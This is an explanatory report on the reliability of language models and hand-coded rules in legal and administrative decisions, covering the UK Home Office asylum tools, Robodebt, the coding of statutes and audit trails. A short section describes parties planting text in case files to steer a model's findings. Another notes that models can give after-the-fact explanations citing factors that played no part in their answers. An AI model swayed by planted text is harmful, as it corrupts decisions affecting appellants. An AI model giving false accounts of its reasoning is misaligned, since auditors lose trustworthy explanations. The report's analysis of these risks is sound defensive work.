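The "not found" option helps only if the model chooses it when it should and the code handles it sensibly. The Polish pipeline assumes a requirement is met when the documents don't mention it, so answering "not found" about a missing power of attorney would not change the result. A model that chooses "not found" too readily sends most of the work back to the clerks.

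Using a model to fix an answer's format can also introduce errors, because the model could change a value along with the format. In the Polish pipeline, GPT-4o corrected badly formatted output and converted all of the small Bielik model's answers.

### Text aimed at the model

The parties write much of a case file, and one of them could deliberately cause a misreading by including text meant to influence the model. In an agent, such text might lead the model to skip a check or use a tool it should not use. In a fixed flow, the code still runs every planned check and applies the same 30-day limit. But the model processes the planted text with the rest of the page and may return a different finding because of it. That finding can send the case down a different branch written by the programmers, including the one that raises no flag.

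Checking quotations gives little protection against planted text, because the planted words are in the file. Narrow questions probably give more, because planted text has less room to influence an answer about the date on a stamp than one about whether a declaration is adequate.

### Asking the same question again

Zhang and colleagues found that three models answered less consistently when parts of the request varied than when the requests were identical. The contract, the statement to be judged and the right answer stayed the same. In some requests the model saw only that statement, while in others it saw all 17 statements about the contract and had to label either one or all of them. Over 12 such requests per question, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a consistent answer on 27 of the 30 questions, compared with all 30 when the requests were identical. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 29 to 23, and GPT-5.6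 Terra from 24 to 22.

The order of the answers also affected Claude Haiku 4.5. When the program requested the answer last instead of first, 14 of 90 answers changed, 12 of them from right to wrong. Developers who put many questions into one call to save money should therefore test that arrangement separately.

*Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked fifteen models whether each of 138 scenarios was "covered" or "not covered", using nine wordings of each question. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both answers, depending on the wording. A fixed flow hides this variation because it always uses the same wording, so its answers may be consistent and still depend on that wording.

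A model's answers vary more between runs on longer extraction tasks than on questions with a few permitted answers. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model twice extracted the legal issues and cited provisions from 50 judgments. The two runs had an F1 score, which is 100% when two lists match completely, of 78.3% on the issues and 73.2% on the citations. Two human experts scored 88.1% and 97.1% against each other. The gap on citations is striking because finding them is mostly a reading task.

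After the 2025 experiment in which older models changed their answers about who should win an appeal, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert compare pairs of opposite answers from the same model. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument, so a reviewer who saw only one would have had little reason to question it.

### Twelve checks with a 3% error rate

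Suppose a program runs 12 checks on every case, and each check wrongly flags 3% of the requirements that are satisfied. If the errors are independent, about 31% of the cases that meet all 12 requirements will still get at least one false flag (1 − 0.97¹²). The error rate was higher in the Los Angeles trial, where students who used the Default Assistant wrongly rejected about 75 of 1,339 satisfied requirements, or nearly 6%.

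If 100 of 1,000 cases have a defect and the program flags all 100, it will also flag about 276 of the 900 sound cases. So only 27% of the 376 flagged cases are defective. The share is lower if the program misses some defects.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a badly scanned file can affect every check. The table compares independent errors with the opposite extreme, where all the false flags fall on the same few cases.

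| Per 1,000 cases, 100 of them defective | Independent errors | All false flags in the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| False flags on sound cases | 324 | 324 |
| Sound cases with at least one false flag | 276 | 27 |
| Share of flagged cases that are truly defective | 27% | 79% |

Both columns have the same number of false flags, but in the second each affected case has 12 of them. A real system will fall somewhere in between, so developers cannot work out the reviewers' workload from each check's error rate alone. They have to count flagged cases in a trial.

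Flags can save time even when most of them are wrong. At four minutes per case, reviewing 376 flagged cases takes about 25 hours, compared with 67 hours for all 1,000. But reviewers who find nothing wrong in three out of four flagged cases may start to dismiss flags without looking. Cutting the error rate of each check from 3% to 1% would raise the share of flagged cases that are actually defective to about half.

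Correlated errors are worse when the errors are missed defects. If one poor scan makes the model miss a late filing, an unpaid fee and a missing signature, none of those checks can compensate for the others, and a case with three defects goes through without a flag.

### Asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

The error rates of two tools at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, give some idea of how often models misread documents in real administration. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) summarizes the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search (APS) finds and summarizes official information about conditions in the claimant's country. Both write free text instead of narrow findings, so their error rates do not apply directly to a system in which the model returns a single date.

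The ministry tried both tools in 2024 and published the results in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Technical specialists read every ACS summary before a decision-maker could use it and removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete. Decision-makers who received the remaining summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing transcripts than a comparison group, based on 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. APS saved 37 minutes per case, based on 270 cases with the tool and 214 without. Staff logged this information themselves.

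In samples of decisions, quality was about the same with and without each tool. For ACS, specialists had already removed the faulty summaries, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when a decision-maker receives one. The frequently cited figure that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries comes from a survey with 26 responses, so it represents about six people.

The ministry has since given both tools to all asylum decision-makers, APS from July 2025 and ACS from April 2026. These dates come from *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation based on ministers' answers and freedom of information responses. It was published by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the government to suspend both tools. According to the group, both tools use the older GPT-4o, so a newer model might make fewer mistakes.

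Home Office specialists checked 203 ACS summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Of the 56 summaries that went to a second review, 30 failed again. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the true failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%, well above the pilot's 9%.

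However, the two checks used different standards. Under the newer marking form, described in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a summary fails if it is factually inconsistent or if the specialist does not consider it useful for getting to know the case. Leaving out the most important facts lowers another score but cannot by itself make the summary fail, whereas the pilot removed summaries with missing information. The 22% may therefore include accurate but unhelpful summaries and exclude some that omitted important facts.

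The sample is also small. Illingworth estimates that the ministry handled about 70,000 cases in those four months, in which case the specialists checked about three in every thousand. APS gets even less checking. According to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister answered in April that expert testing of APS was continuing, but the Electronic Immigration Network reports that it had stopped by August.

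The Home Office defends the tools by saying that people make the decisions. In a reply to WIRED quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), it said the tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims". It has also promised to publish updated evaluations. According to the minister's answer, decision-makers must read all the evidence in a case.

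Illingworth sees a tension here, because the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing the transcript, which is hard to explain if decision-makers still read all of it. They may read faster because they already know the outline of the case, and users in the pilot did describe the summaries as a refresher. But the evaluation did not test whether they read faster or read less. They would be likely to notice that the summary had left something out only if they still read the whole transcript.

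The people who are supposed to catch these errors are under pressure. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026) calculated that 54% of sampled asylum decisions in the year to October 2025 met the Home Office's quality standard. The Home Office put that share at 62%. Tuckett also calculated that 6% of the decisions probably had the wrong outcome. In a survey of 252 decision-makers, 84% answered that senior managers prioritized quantity over quality. Human decisions therefore set a low standard for the tools to match, but their poor quality also makes human review a weaker safeguard than the Home Office's reply implies.

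*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), a study of child welfare in Canada, suggests that errors may occur where people most want help. The researchers used Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, to search caseworkers' notes for signs that families were making progress toward agreed goals. The tools could point to progress or to departures from the plan, but they failed to detect developments that take a social worker's training and judgment to recognize.

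### Catching misreadings

Code can reject impossible values. The appellant wrote the letter on 1 June, so the registry cannot have received it earlier, and code can send a finding of 3 May to a clerk. The same check will accept 3 June, which is possible but wrong. Comparing the finding with a second record is a stronger check. If the registry also logs incoming mail in its database, code can compare the two dates, though the tribunal may then not need a model for this question.

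Another remedy is to have a model read the document again. If two readings were each wrong 3% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in fewer than one case in a thousand. But a model often repeats its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues asked four systems one question about each of 93 further contracts, asking it 12 times in the different forms of request. The table shows the results for the three language models.

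| Model | All answers correct | Questions with 12 identical answers | Identical answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 76 of 93 | 70 of 76 (92%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.0% | 72 of 93 | 64 of 72 (89%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.6% | 77 of 93 | 66 of 77 (86%) |

A program could accept an answer only when all 12 responses agree and send the rest to a person. With Sonnet, people would receive 17 of the 93 questions, and accuracy on the others would rise from about 85% to 92%. Six of the accepted answers would still be wrong. A majority vote, which sends fewer questions to a person, brought only small and uncertain gains in the same study.

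A different model would make different mistakes to some extent. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, the questions to which a model gave unstable answers were mostly different for each model. But the three models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers, and with the courts on only 46% to 54%, so a second model would often have confirmed an answer that the court had rejected. The summaries given to the models may have favored one side, which would push all of them toward the same answer.

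*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested models on grading written answers and describes two types of model in its title as "Wrong in the Same Places". GPT-4o marked the Polish exam generously, which is also a warning.

The grading study also offers some support for abstention, in which the program does not use a doubtful answer. One of the models studied, Jev, reports a probability with each verdict. When the researchers ran Jev five times on the same material, every verdict that changed had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A program could send those cases to a person and remove most of the variation. This check would not catch wrong answers with probabilities far from 0.5, and many language models give no usable probability.

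The remaining doubtful cases go to people, who need a quick way to check them. The Home Office left source references out of the ACS summaries to keep the pilot simple, and some users reported that they saved little time as a result. A finding with a quotation and a page number is easier to check than a summary of a 50-page interview.

All these remedies apply to cases already marked as doubtful. People also have to read a random sample of the cases that the program passed, to find defects behind findings that are confident and plausible but wrong. If one in a hundred passed cases has a hidden defect, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

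## What happens when the coded rules are wrong?

Coded rules can cause errors even when the model reads every page correctly. Suppose the model reports the right date from the registry's stamp, but the programmers counted the day of notification as the first of the 30 days. The code then puts the deadline for the late appeal on 2 June instead of 3 June, and it wrongly flags every appeal that arrives on the last permitted day. A reviewer won't catch this error by comparing the finding with the stamp, because the two match.

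Code gives the same result for the same facts, but that result may be unlawful. Simpson and colleagues carefully describe their rule engine as "exactly consistent with the authored specification", which means that it follows the rules as somebody wrote them down. If the writer misunderstood the statute, the engine will consistently apply the mistaken rule.

### Why coding a statute takes interpretation

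Legislators write for readers who can fill in what the text leaves out. A program needs a rule for every case in advance, so whoever writes the code has to fill those gaps.

Even small words can cause coding errors. If a tribunal's rules allow extra time for "appellants in hospital and appellants abroad", most readers will understand that either group qualifies. But if a programmer copies the "and" into code as a logical AND, only appellants who are in hospital abroad will get extra time.

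Rules that set time limits are often incomplete too. If an appellant has one month from notification and the notice arrives on 31 January, it may be unclear whether the month ends on the last day of February or a few days into March. A clerk who meets this problem once every several years can ask a lawyer. If nobody considered it when writing a program, the deadline will be whatever date the programming language's date function returns.

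Part of the rule may also be in another act. The time limit for Polish procurement appeals comes from the Public Procurement Law, but the rules for counting the days are in the Civil Code. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, collected the legal articles behind 95 programs that a Dutch government website uses to tell people whether they need a permit. The programs' own links led to 316 references. Following cross-references within the same act added 27 more but would still miss an exception in a different act.

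Discretion is harder to code because a program needs a definite test. A power to accept late appeals "where reasonable" might become a rule that accepts appeals up to seven days late. A tribunal can openly adopt such a limit as its policy, but a programmer who needs a number may pick one without anyone noticing that this is a legal decision.

Code can also draw a broader conclusion than the rule supports. *From Text to Structure* (Janatian, Westermann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an article of the Civil Code of Quebec that bars people from adopting anyone less than 18 years younger than themselves, unless that person is their spouse's child. Code that answers "may adopt" whenever the age gap is large enough would be wrong, because the applicant may still fail some other requirement. It should answer only that this article does not prevent the adoption.

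### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a wrong rule can do. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid social security benefits. In 2023, a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that the scheme's method did not produce accurate results or comply with the Social Security Act 1991.

No language model was involved. The inquiry's report, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, describes "a system of business rules" that was "extremely rigid" and would stay in place until people changed it. Extracts from the same report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, which an advocacy group compiled, explain how the process worked:

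1. The Department of Human Services obtained the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office for each benefit recipient.
2. A program compared this figure with the income the recipient had declared to the department. If the two differed, the recipient had to go online and explain why.
3. If the recipient did not respond or could not explain the difference, the program divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period.
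4. Wherever the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit for that fortnight, the department treated the difference as a debt.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and lives on benefits in the second half with no other income. The person correctly declares zero for each of those 13 fortnights. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. (These terms are invented.)

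| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit received | none | A$600 |
| Income after averaging over 26 fortnights | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due at the averaged income | none claimed | A$200 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed debt comes to A$5,200, although the person owes nothing. The yearly total and the division are correct, but the assumption that the income arrived in equal amounts all year is wrong.

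The program often averaged income over the employment period the employer had reported rather than the full year. If the employer in this example had reported the correct half-year, the program would have calculated A$2,000 for each of those fortnights and zero for the rest, and there would have been no false debt. But the reported period could be wrong, and averaging also fails for anyone whose hours change from week to week. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, noted on Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to have uneven incomes within a tax year because the tax and academic years do not coincide.

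### Why the scheme was unlawful

The government admitted in court that it had no legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging. The declarations in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) cover debts for which the government had no other evidence that the person probably earned a constant amount each fortnight. Averaging was not always wrong, and officials had used it before Robodebt in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that it reflected their actual income. Robodebt applied it automatically to people who had failed to prove otherwise.

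Robodebt also shifted the work of finding the facts from compliance officers to recipients. Previously, officers examined the file and could use legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, though nobody had warned them at the time to keep the evidence.

The department could also add a 10% penalty, which would be A$520 in the example. According to the extracts, a lawful penalty required concluding, on strong evidence, that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income. The system skipped that judgment and treated the averaged figure as conclusive.

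The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. The government recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, partly by taking tax refunds and deducting money from later benefits. The judge also referred to many documented deaths connected to these debts.

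The government withdrew the debts and promised to refund what it had collected. It agreed to pay a further A$112 million in a first class action settlement, which the court approved in 2021. After the inquiry uncovered new evidence, the court set that settlement aside in June 2026 and approved A$475 million in compensation. Of that, A$35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation. SBS reports that about 125,000 people had registered to claim.

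Robodebt's code did what senior officials wanted, although legal advice in 2014 had already warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The fault was not a programmer's misreading of a difficult statute. A language model would have produced the same debts if the department had put the same averaging rule in its prompt.

### Would two people write the same rules?

Careful coders can also interpret the same statutory language differently without any pressure from above. The 2023 Quebec study gives some idea of how often two versions of a rule differ. Four of its authors, all with some legal education, turned 40 articles of the Civil Code into diagrams of questions and conclusions, and GPT-4 did the same from the text alone. The logic of the two versions matched perfectly for only eight articles.

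Most of the other 32 differences were probably less serious than they sound. The authors judged GPT-4's logic to be as good as their own in 27 of the 40 cases. They found that an article could often be divided into questions in more than one valid way. One coder might ask "Is the tenant three weeks late with the rent?" while another might first ask whether rent is due and then how late it is, and both programs would give the same answers.

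Other differences came from ambiguous articles or from mistakes by both people and the model. In five cases, a person found a logical error in their own version after reading GPT-4's. The team chose these short articles because they did not refer to any others, so longer statutes should produce more such errors.

The comparison was between people and a model, so it does not show how often two people would disagree. It suggests that a team could find out better by running two versions on the same cases than by comparing their structure. The team can then look at every case in which the answers differ, since each one points to a coding error or to a question of interpretation that someone has to settle.

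The Delos contract test was a comparison of this kind. The two separately written sets of rules gave different results only twice, both times because the small model that supplies the facts made an error. But tables of rates and surcharges leave less to interpret than most statutes, and a comparison can't reveal a misreading that both teams share.

### Can a language model write the rules?

GPT-4's drafts in the Quebec study were already useful in 2023. In a blind comparison, the evaluators preferred GPT-4's version for 15 articles and the human version for 16, and found the two equivalent for nine. The study's headline result is therefore that 60% of GPT-4's drafts were as good as the human versions or better. However, the evaluators preferred the human version for five of the eight hardest articles. They had also written the human versions themselves, and they judged which draft looked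 better without running either one on cases.

Graus ran the drafts in a 2026 study of Dutch programs that members of the public use to find out what the Environment and Planning Act requires. The programs are networks of decision tables. One determines whether someone who plans a wind turbine must notify the authorities first. The answer is yes only if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor more than two meters across, is not part of a wind farm of three or more turbines, and is not in the North Sea.

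Graus had GPT-5.1 write each of the 95 programs five times under each of four conditions, producing 1,900 drafts. The model received the relevant legal text and one example of a finished program for a different activity. In some runs it also received a list of the inputs the program should use and the outputs it could give.

For 58 of the 95 programs, it was practical to test every combination of inputs, which gave 13,080 test cases. On average, the drafts gave the same answer as the official program in 51% of cases, or 53% when the prompt also labeled who does what in the legal text. Results varied widely between attempts. The best of the five drafts matched the official program in every case for 19 of the 58 programs, and in at least 90% of cases for 29.

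An agency could use those good drafts if it could recognize them. Graus picked them out by comparing them with a program experts had already written. An agency coding a new law has no such program, so it needs lawyers to work out the right answers for a set of cases.

A draft's resemblance to the official program is a poor guide to whether it gives the same answers. A draft about the noise requirements for wind turbines had a similarity score of 0.85 out of 1 but gave the same answer as the official program in only 30% of cases. A draft about alarm systems scored 0.37 and gave the same answer in every case. It had two decision tables, compared with nine in the official version, because it left out steps that did not affect the result.

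This matters for the study's main practical advice, which is to specify the inputs and outputs first. Doing so raised the similarity score by 37% for one type of program and 54% for the other. Graus did not test the answers of drafts written without a specification, because those drafts used different inputs from the official programs and could not run on the same cases. It is therefore unproven whether a specification makes the answers more correct. The advice still makes sense, because experts have to decide which facts are relevant in any case, and fixing the inputs makes it possible to test the draft.

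The 51% to 53% figures may understate what models can do now. Graus switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning, and the model is about a year old. Many of the programs also contain a placeholder that is always false, and without those programs the average for one type rises from 43% to 57%. On the other hand, about 90% of the rules in the official programs have only one condition, so they are simpler than the nested exceptions that caused trouble for models in the Aethis tests. Graus also treated the official programs as correct without checking them against the law.

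### Test cases written by lawyers

A test case for a coded rule is a set of facts and the result the law requires. The program has to pass every test before an agency uses it and again after every change. A lawyer should work out the expected result from the statute. If someone gets it by running the program, the test will only show whether the program's output has changed, not whether it is legally correct.

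For the 30-day limit, a lawyer might write tests for an appeal that arrives on the last permitted day, one that arrives a day later, and one whose deadline falls on a public holiday. The first test would fail if the code wrongly counted the day of notification. The error in Robodebt would have shown up in a single test, in which a person earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, and the expected debt was zero.

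The choice of test cases matters more than their number. The wind turbine program has four yes-or-no inputs, which give 16 combinations, and only one of them requires notification. A program that always answered "no" would be right in 15 of the 16, or 94%. Five tests would do better if they covered the combination that requires notification and the four that differ from it in a single condition. The program that always answers "no" fails the first test, and a program that ignores one of the conditions fails one of the others.

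Software can do part of the checking. DACL rejects overlapping price brackets, and Simpson and colleagues point out that a solver can prove a set of rules has no contradictions or unreachable branches. Such checks compare the rules only with each other. Robodebt's averaging rule would have passed them, because dividing a yearly income by 26 is internally consistent.

Lawyers can misread a statute too, so it helps if the person who interpreted the law for the programmers does not also write the tests. That would catch an honest mistake, but it would not have been enough in a department where, according to the inquiry's report, managers measured success by the number of completed reviews and the money saved.

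### Links, dates and changes in the law

Each coded rule should have a link to the provision it applies. The Dutch programs have such links, which is how Graus could find the legal text behind them. When parliament amends an article, the agency can follow the links from that article to list every rule that may need to change. The links also make it easier to notice a rule with no provision behind it. It would have been difficult, for example, to name a section that allowed the department to spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights without other evidence.

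The program has to keep old rules after the law changes. Suppose the tribunal extends its time limit from 30 to 45 days on 1 January 2027. An appellant who received a decision on 20 December 2026 files an appeal 36 days later, on 25 January, which is late under the old limit but in time under the new one. The transitional provision determines which limit applies, and it might cover only decisions notified after 1 January or every appeal whose time had not yet run out. The program therefore needs both limits, the dates on which they apply, and a rule for choosing between them. If a programmer just replaces 30 with 45, the program could get this appeal wrong, and it will apply the wrong limit whenever someone reopens an older case.

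Simpson and colleagues likewise recommend keeping rules in numbered versions, together with tests that experts have approved. Somebody has to notice when a new version is needed, so an agency should make one person responsible for following amendments and court rulings. Before a change takes effect, lawyers can revise the tests and programmers can run the old and new versions on past cases. The cases whose results differ should be the ones the amendment was meant to affect. If the new version is not ready in time, the safest course is to switch off the rule and send the affected cases to clerks.

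The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that proposals for new government programs state whether the law has to change before the program can operate lawfully, and include any legal advice on that question. It also recommended that agencies have a system for identifying important tribunal rulings and bringing them to senior officials. Finally, it recommended documenting which groups a compliance program must exclude and putting those exclusions into the technical specification, so that an exception in a policy document is not left out of the code.

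### Can one correction repair every case?

Defenders of coded rules usually argue that an agency can correct an error in one place and reopen every affected case. They also assume that somebody will find the error, on the grounds that anyone who can read the code can see it. Simpson and colleagues similarly argue that their design moves uncertainty to the stage when people write the rules, where it is "deliberate and audited".

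Robodebt supports the claim about repair. Once the government accepted that the averaging rule was unlawful, it could withdraw the debts of everyone affected, including people who had never complained. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. By November 2020, when the parties first settled the class action, it had refunded A$707.9 million, about 94% of what it had collected.

To correct the error, the department had to separate debts based on averaging from those it had calculated with payslips or bank statements. The judge who approved the first settlement described this as a huge program at public expense. The refunds also came too late to undo much of the harm.

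Robodebt gives much less support to the claim that a visible error will soon be found and corrected. The formula was simple enough to check by hand, and people did notice the problem. Whiteford warned about it in 2017 and recalled in ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he had thought "they can't possibly have done that". The table lists some of the government's chances to stop the scheme.

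| Date | Chance to correct the rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Legal advice questioned the use of averaging | The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem |
| 2015 | A pilot indicated that 60% of planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate | The department expanded the scheme |
| January 2017 | The department paused the system after public criticism | It made improvements and kept averaging |
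| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, completed an investigation | The Ombudsman found the system consistent with the law, and it resumed |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

Only people who can see the code or get an honest description of it can see an error in it. The proposal for the Cabinet committee contained an assurance that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being prepared, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the four other people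 it investigated.

Individual appeals did not solve the problem either. According to the Federal Court, the government continued the scheme despite numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging as the basis for a debt. Each decision helped the person who had appealed, but the program kept applying the rule to everyone else because nobody with the power to change it acted on the rulings.

Automation increased the damage. Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 income discrepancies for each financial year. Robodebt initially covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, about 14 times as many per year. Human officers following a bad instruction would also have harmed people, but they could not have worked at that rate, and some might have questioned the instruction when they saw the files.

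In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that recent Australian reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the more powerful structural causes of failures like Robodebt. Testing and versioning do little about those causes either. The 2015 pilot produced an alarming result, but this did not stop the scheme.

An agency can reduce that risk by deciding in advance what will make it suspend a rule. The tribunal in the late appeal example could require that once one appellant shows the coded deadline is a day early, its registry stops using it until a lawyer has checked it. The registry could then search its records for every appeal it had flagged as exactly one day late and reopen them. But it could not find the people who saw the wrong deadline on a notice and never filed. If the mistake had instead given appellants an extra day, they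 would have had no reason to complain, and the error might have lasted until an opposing party counted the days.

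## What can a reviewer, an auditor or the person affected check?

An opposing party can count the days only if someone recorded the dates. A trace records them, along with each program step's input and output. A reviewer at the registry would use the trace to decide one flagged case in a few minutes. An auditor might check a year later how well the system handles thousands of cases. The appellant may have only a letter stating that the appeal was late.

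### A complete trace of the late appeal

The table shows what the full trace might contain, with invented version numbers, times and wording. The last column shows whether an auditor who repeated the step would be certain to get the same entry.

| Entry | What the program stored | Same on a rerun? |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Appeal letter, three pages, scanned on 5 June 2026, with a digital fingerprint of the file; text recognition software, version 4.1 | Yes, with the same file and software |
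| Notification date | 4 May 2026, as the registry's database showed it on 8 June | Only from the stored copy, since a clerk may have changed the database |
| Search query | "registry stamp date received", version 7 | Yes |
| Pages returned | Page 1 of the letter | Yes, if the tribunal kept the search software and its index |
| Prompt and model | Full text of prompt version 12; the model's name, dated version and settings | The prompt, yes; the model, only while the provider offers that version |
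| Finding | 5 June 2026 | No |
| Quotation | "RECEIVED 5 JUNE 2026", page 1 | No |
| Check of the finding | Valid date; quotation found on page 1 | Yes, from the stored finding |
| Coded rule | Time limit for appeals, version 3, with a link to the tribunal's rule | Yes |
| Result | 4 May + 30 days = 3 June; received 5 June; two days late; flag raised | Yes, from the stored finding |
| Reviewer's action | Opened page 1, confirmed the date, sent the question of an excuse to a judge, 8 June, 10:42 | No |

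An auditor cannot count on getting the same result by repeating the model's reading or the reviewer's decision. The auditor can still repeat every other step after the reading by using the stored finding in place of the model. If the auditor gives "5 June" to version 3 of the rule, the program has to raise the same flag. If it doesn't, someone has changed the code or the record.

The auditor can also call the model again, but getting the same answer would not prove that the date is correct, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model since then.

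### Steps, findings and rules

An auditor can use the trace to check whether the required steps ran, whether the documents support each finding, and whether the rule was correct. An auditor who confirms that the steps ran can easily mistake this for evidence that the findings and the rule are also correct.

In a fixed flow, a reviewer can check whether every required step ran. The programmers specified which nodes must run in which circumstances, so a short program can compare that list with the trace of every case, including those no one opened. An agent's trace also lists what ran, but there is no fixed list to compare it with. If the agent never checked for public holidays, a reviewer has to work out whether the case required that check.

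A check of a past decision is only as reliable as the record of that decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a log in which tampering can be detected. Such logs commonly store in each entry a fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one.

The auditor can check whether the finding has support by opening page 1 and reading the stamp, which takes seconds and requires no knowledge of AI. Negative findings take much longer to check. If the model reports no stamp, the auditor has no quotation to look up and has to read the returned pages, then the rest of the file in case the search missed a stamp. Even a correct quotation doesn't rule out a second stamp on a page that the search never returned.

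A trace helps least in checking whether the rule itself is correct. Robodebt could have accurately recorded the yearly income, the number of fortnights, the average and the version of the formula for every debt, and the debts based only on averaging would still have been unlawful. But a trace can show the calculation in a form that a lawyer can criticize. The entry "4 May + 30 days = 3 June", unlike an entry with only the word "late", lets a reader ask whether 4 May should count as the first day.

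Checking a decision also requires someone who understands the code. Kevin De Liban successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that determined how many hours of home care people received. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), he recalls that the state had "nobody on staff" who could explain how the algorithm worked until it had been in use for over a year and a half.

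### Why did the model read it that way?

If the trace contained the incorrect finding "3 June", the auditor could see that the model was given the right page and a clear question, but not why it got the date wrong. A trace records the model's input and output, but not the computation between them, where the error arose.

An auditor could ask the model to explain its answer, but the explanation would also be model output. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, warns that models can justify an answer afterwards by citing constraints that played no part in producing it.

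The missing explanation hardly matters for a date, because the stamp settles the question, but it matters much more when the model assesses whether an excuse was reasonable. A quotation from the medical certificate can prove that the appellant was in hospital, but it can't show why the model still rejected the excuse, and the appellant needs those reasons to challenge the assessment.

### What newer designs add

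A trace can be hard to interpret if nobody knows what text each step received. In many systems, text from earlier steps builds up in the prompt. *NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a language for writing workflows in which each step receives only the inputs that the workflow's author has declared. In the late appeal, the model would get the stamped page and the question about the date, but not the notification date or the 30-day limit. An auditor could then rule out that the model chose a date because it would make the appeal on time or late.

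NormCode also labels each step as one that calls a model or one that only moves data, so an auditor can list the steps where a model could have made a mistake. Guan and colleagues, who are affiliated with the company Psylens.AI, say that LangGraph, the library behind the Default Assistant, shows the order of the steps but not exactly what each step received. Developers who use LangGraph can store every input themselves, but NormCode enforces the separation.

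The evidence for NormCode is limited. It added numbers of up to 150 digits without a mistake, but ordinary Python code produced the sums, so the test shows little about findings from documents. It also ran its own compiler, the program that turns a plan into executable form, as a plan of about 50 steps. Guan and colleagues have not tried it on a legal task or tested whether lawyers find errors faster with it. They consider it excessive for a program with only one or two model calls. It would therefore be excessive for the late appeal, which has one call, but not for a system like the Default Assistant, which has many.

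Mandl and colleagues propose a "deterministic envelope", in which a program treats a model's answer as a working result until the answer meets certain conditions. The developers fix these conditions before the run, and the model cannot change them. For the late appeal, the conditions might be that the finding is a valid date, that the quotation is on the page, and that the date is not earlier than the date of the letter. The program stores the starting state, the path of the run, the conditions, the results of the checks and the accepted state, so an auditor can see why it accepted "5 June".

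The conditions cover only what someone thought to specify. In an example from payment software, Mandl and colleagues describe two versions that both pass every check, although one accepts account numbers with lowercase letters and the other rejects them, because nobody had specified which was right. Similarly, none of the conditions for the late appeal would reject a courier's stamp. The proposal is conceptual, and Mandl and colleagues have not tested it.

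Solozobov compares how many of six kinds of evidence different systems produce without extra work. The six include the context of a decision, its logic, and any intervention by a person. A rule engine produces five of them. A system that combines coded rules with a statistical model produces three, a statistical model with human oversight produces one, and a system in which AI agents delegate tasks to one another produces none.

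A fixed flow with a language model most resembles the combination of rules and a statistical model, but it would probably score lower. Solozobov gives that combination credit for its logic partly because the statistical model has a stored version that returns the same output for the same input, which a commercial language model does not guarantee. His zero for agents does not cover single agents with tightly limited tools. He assigned all the ratings by argument, without examining working systems. The ratings measure how easily evidence becomes available, not whether decisions are correct, and he notes that a trace can accurately record the information a system received even when it should have received different information.

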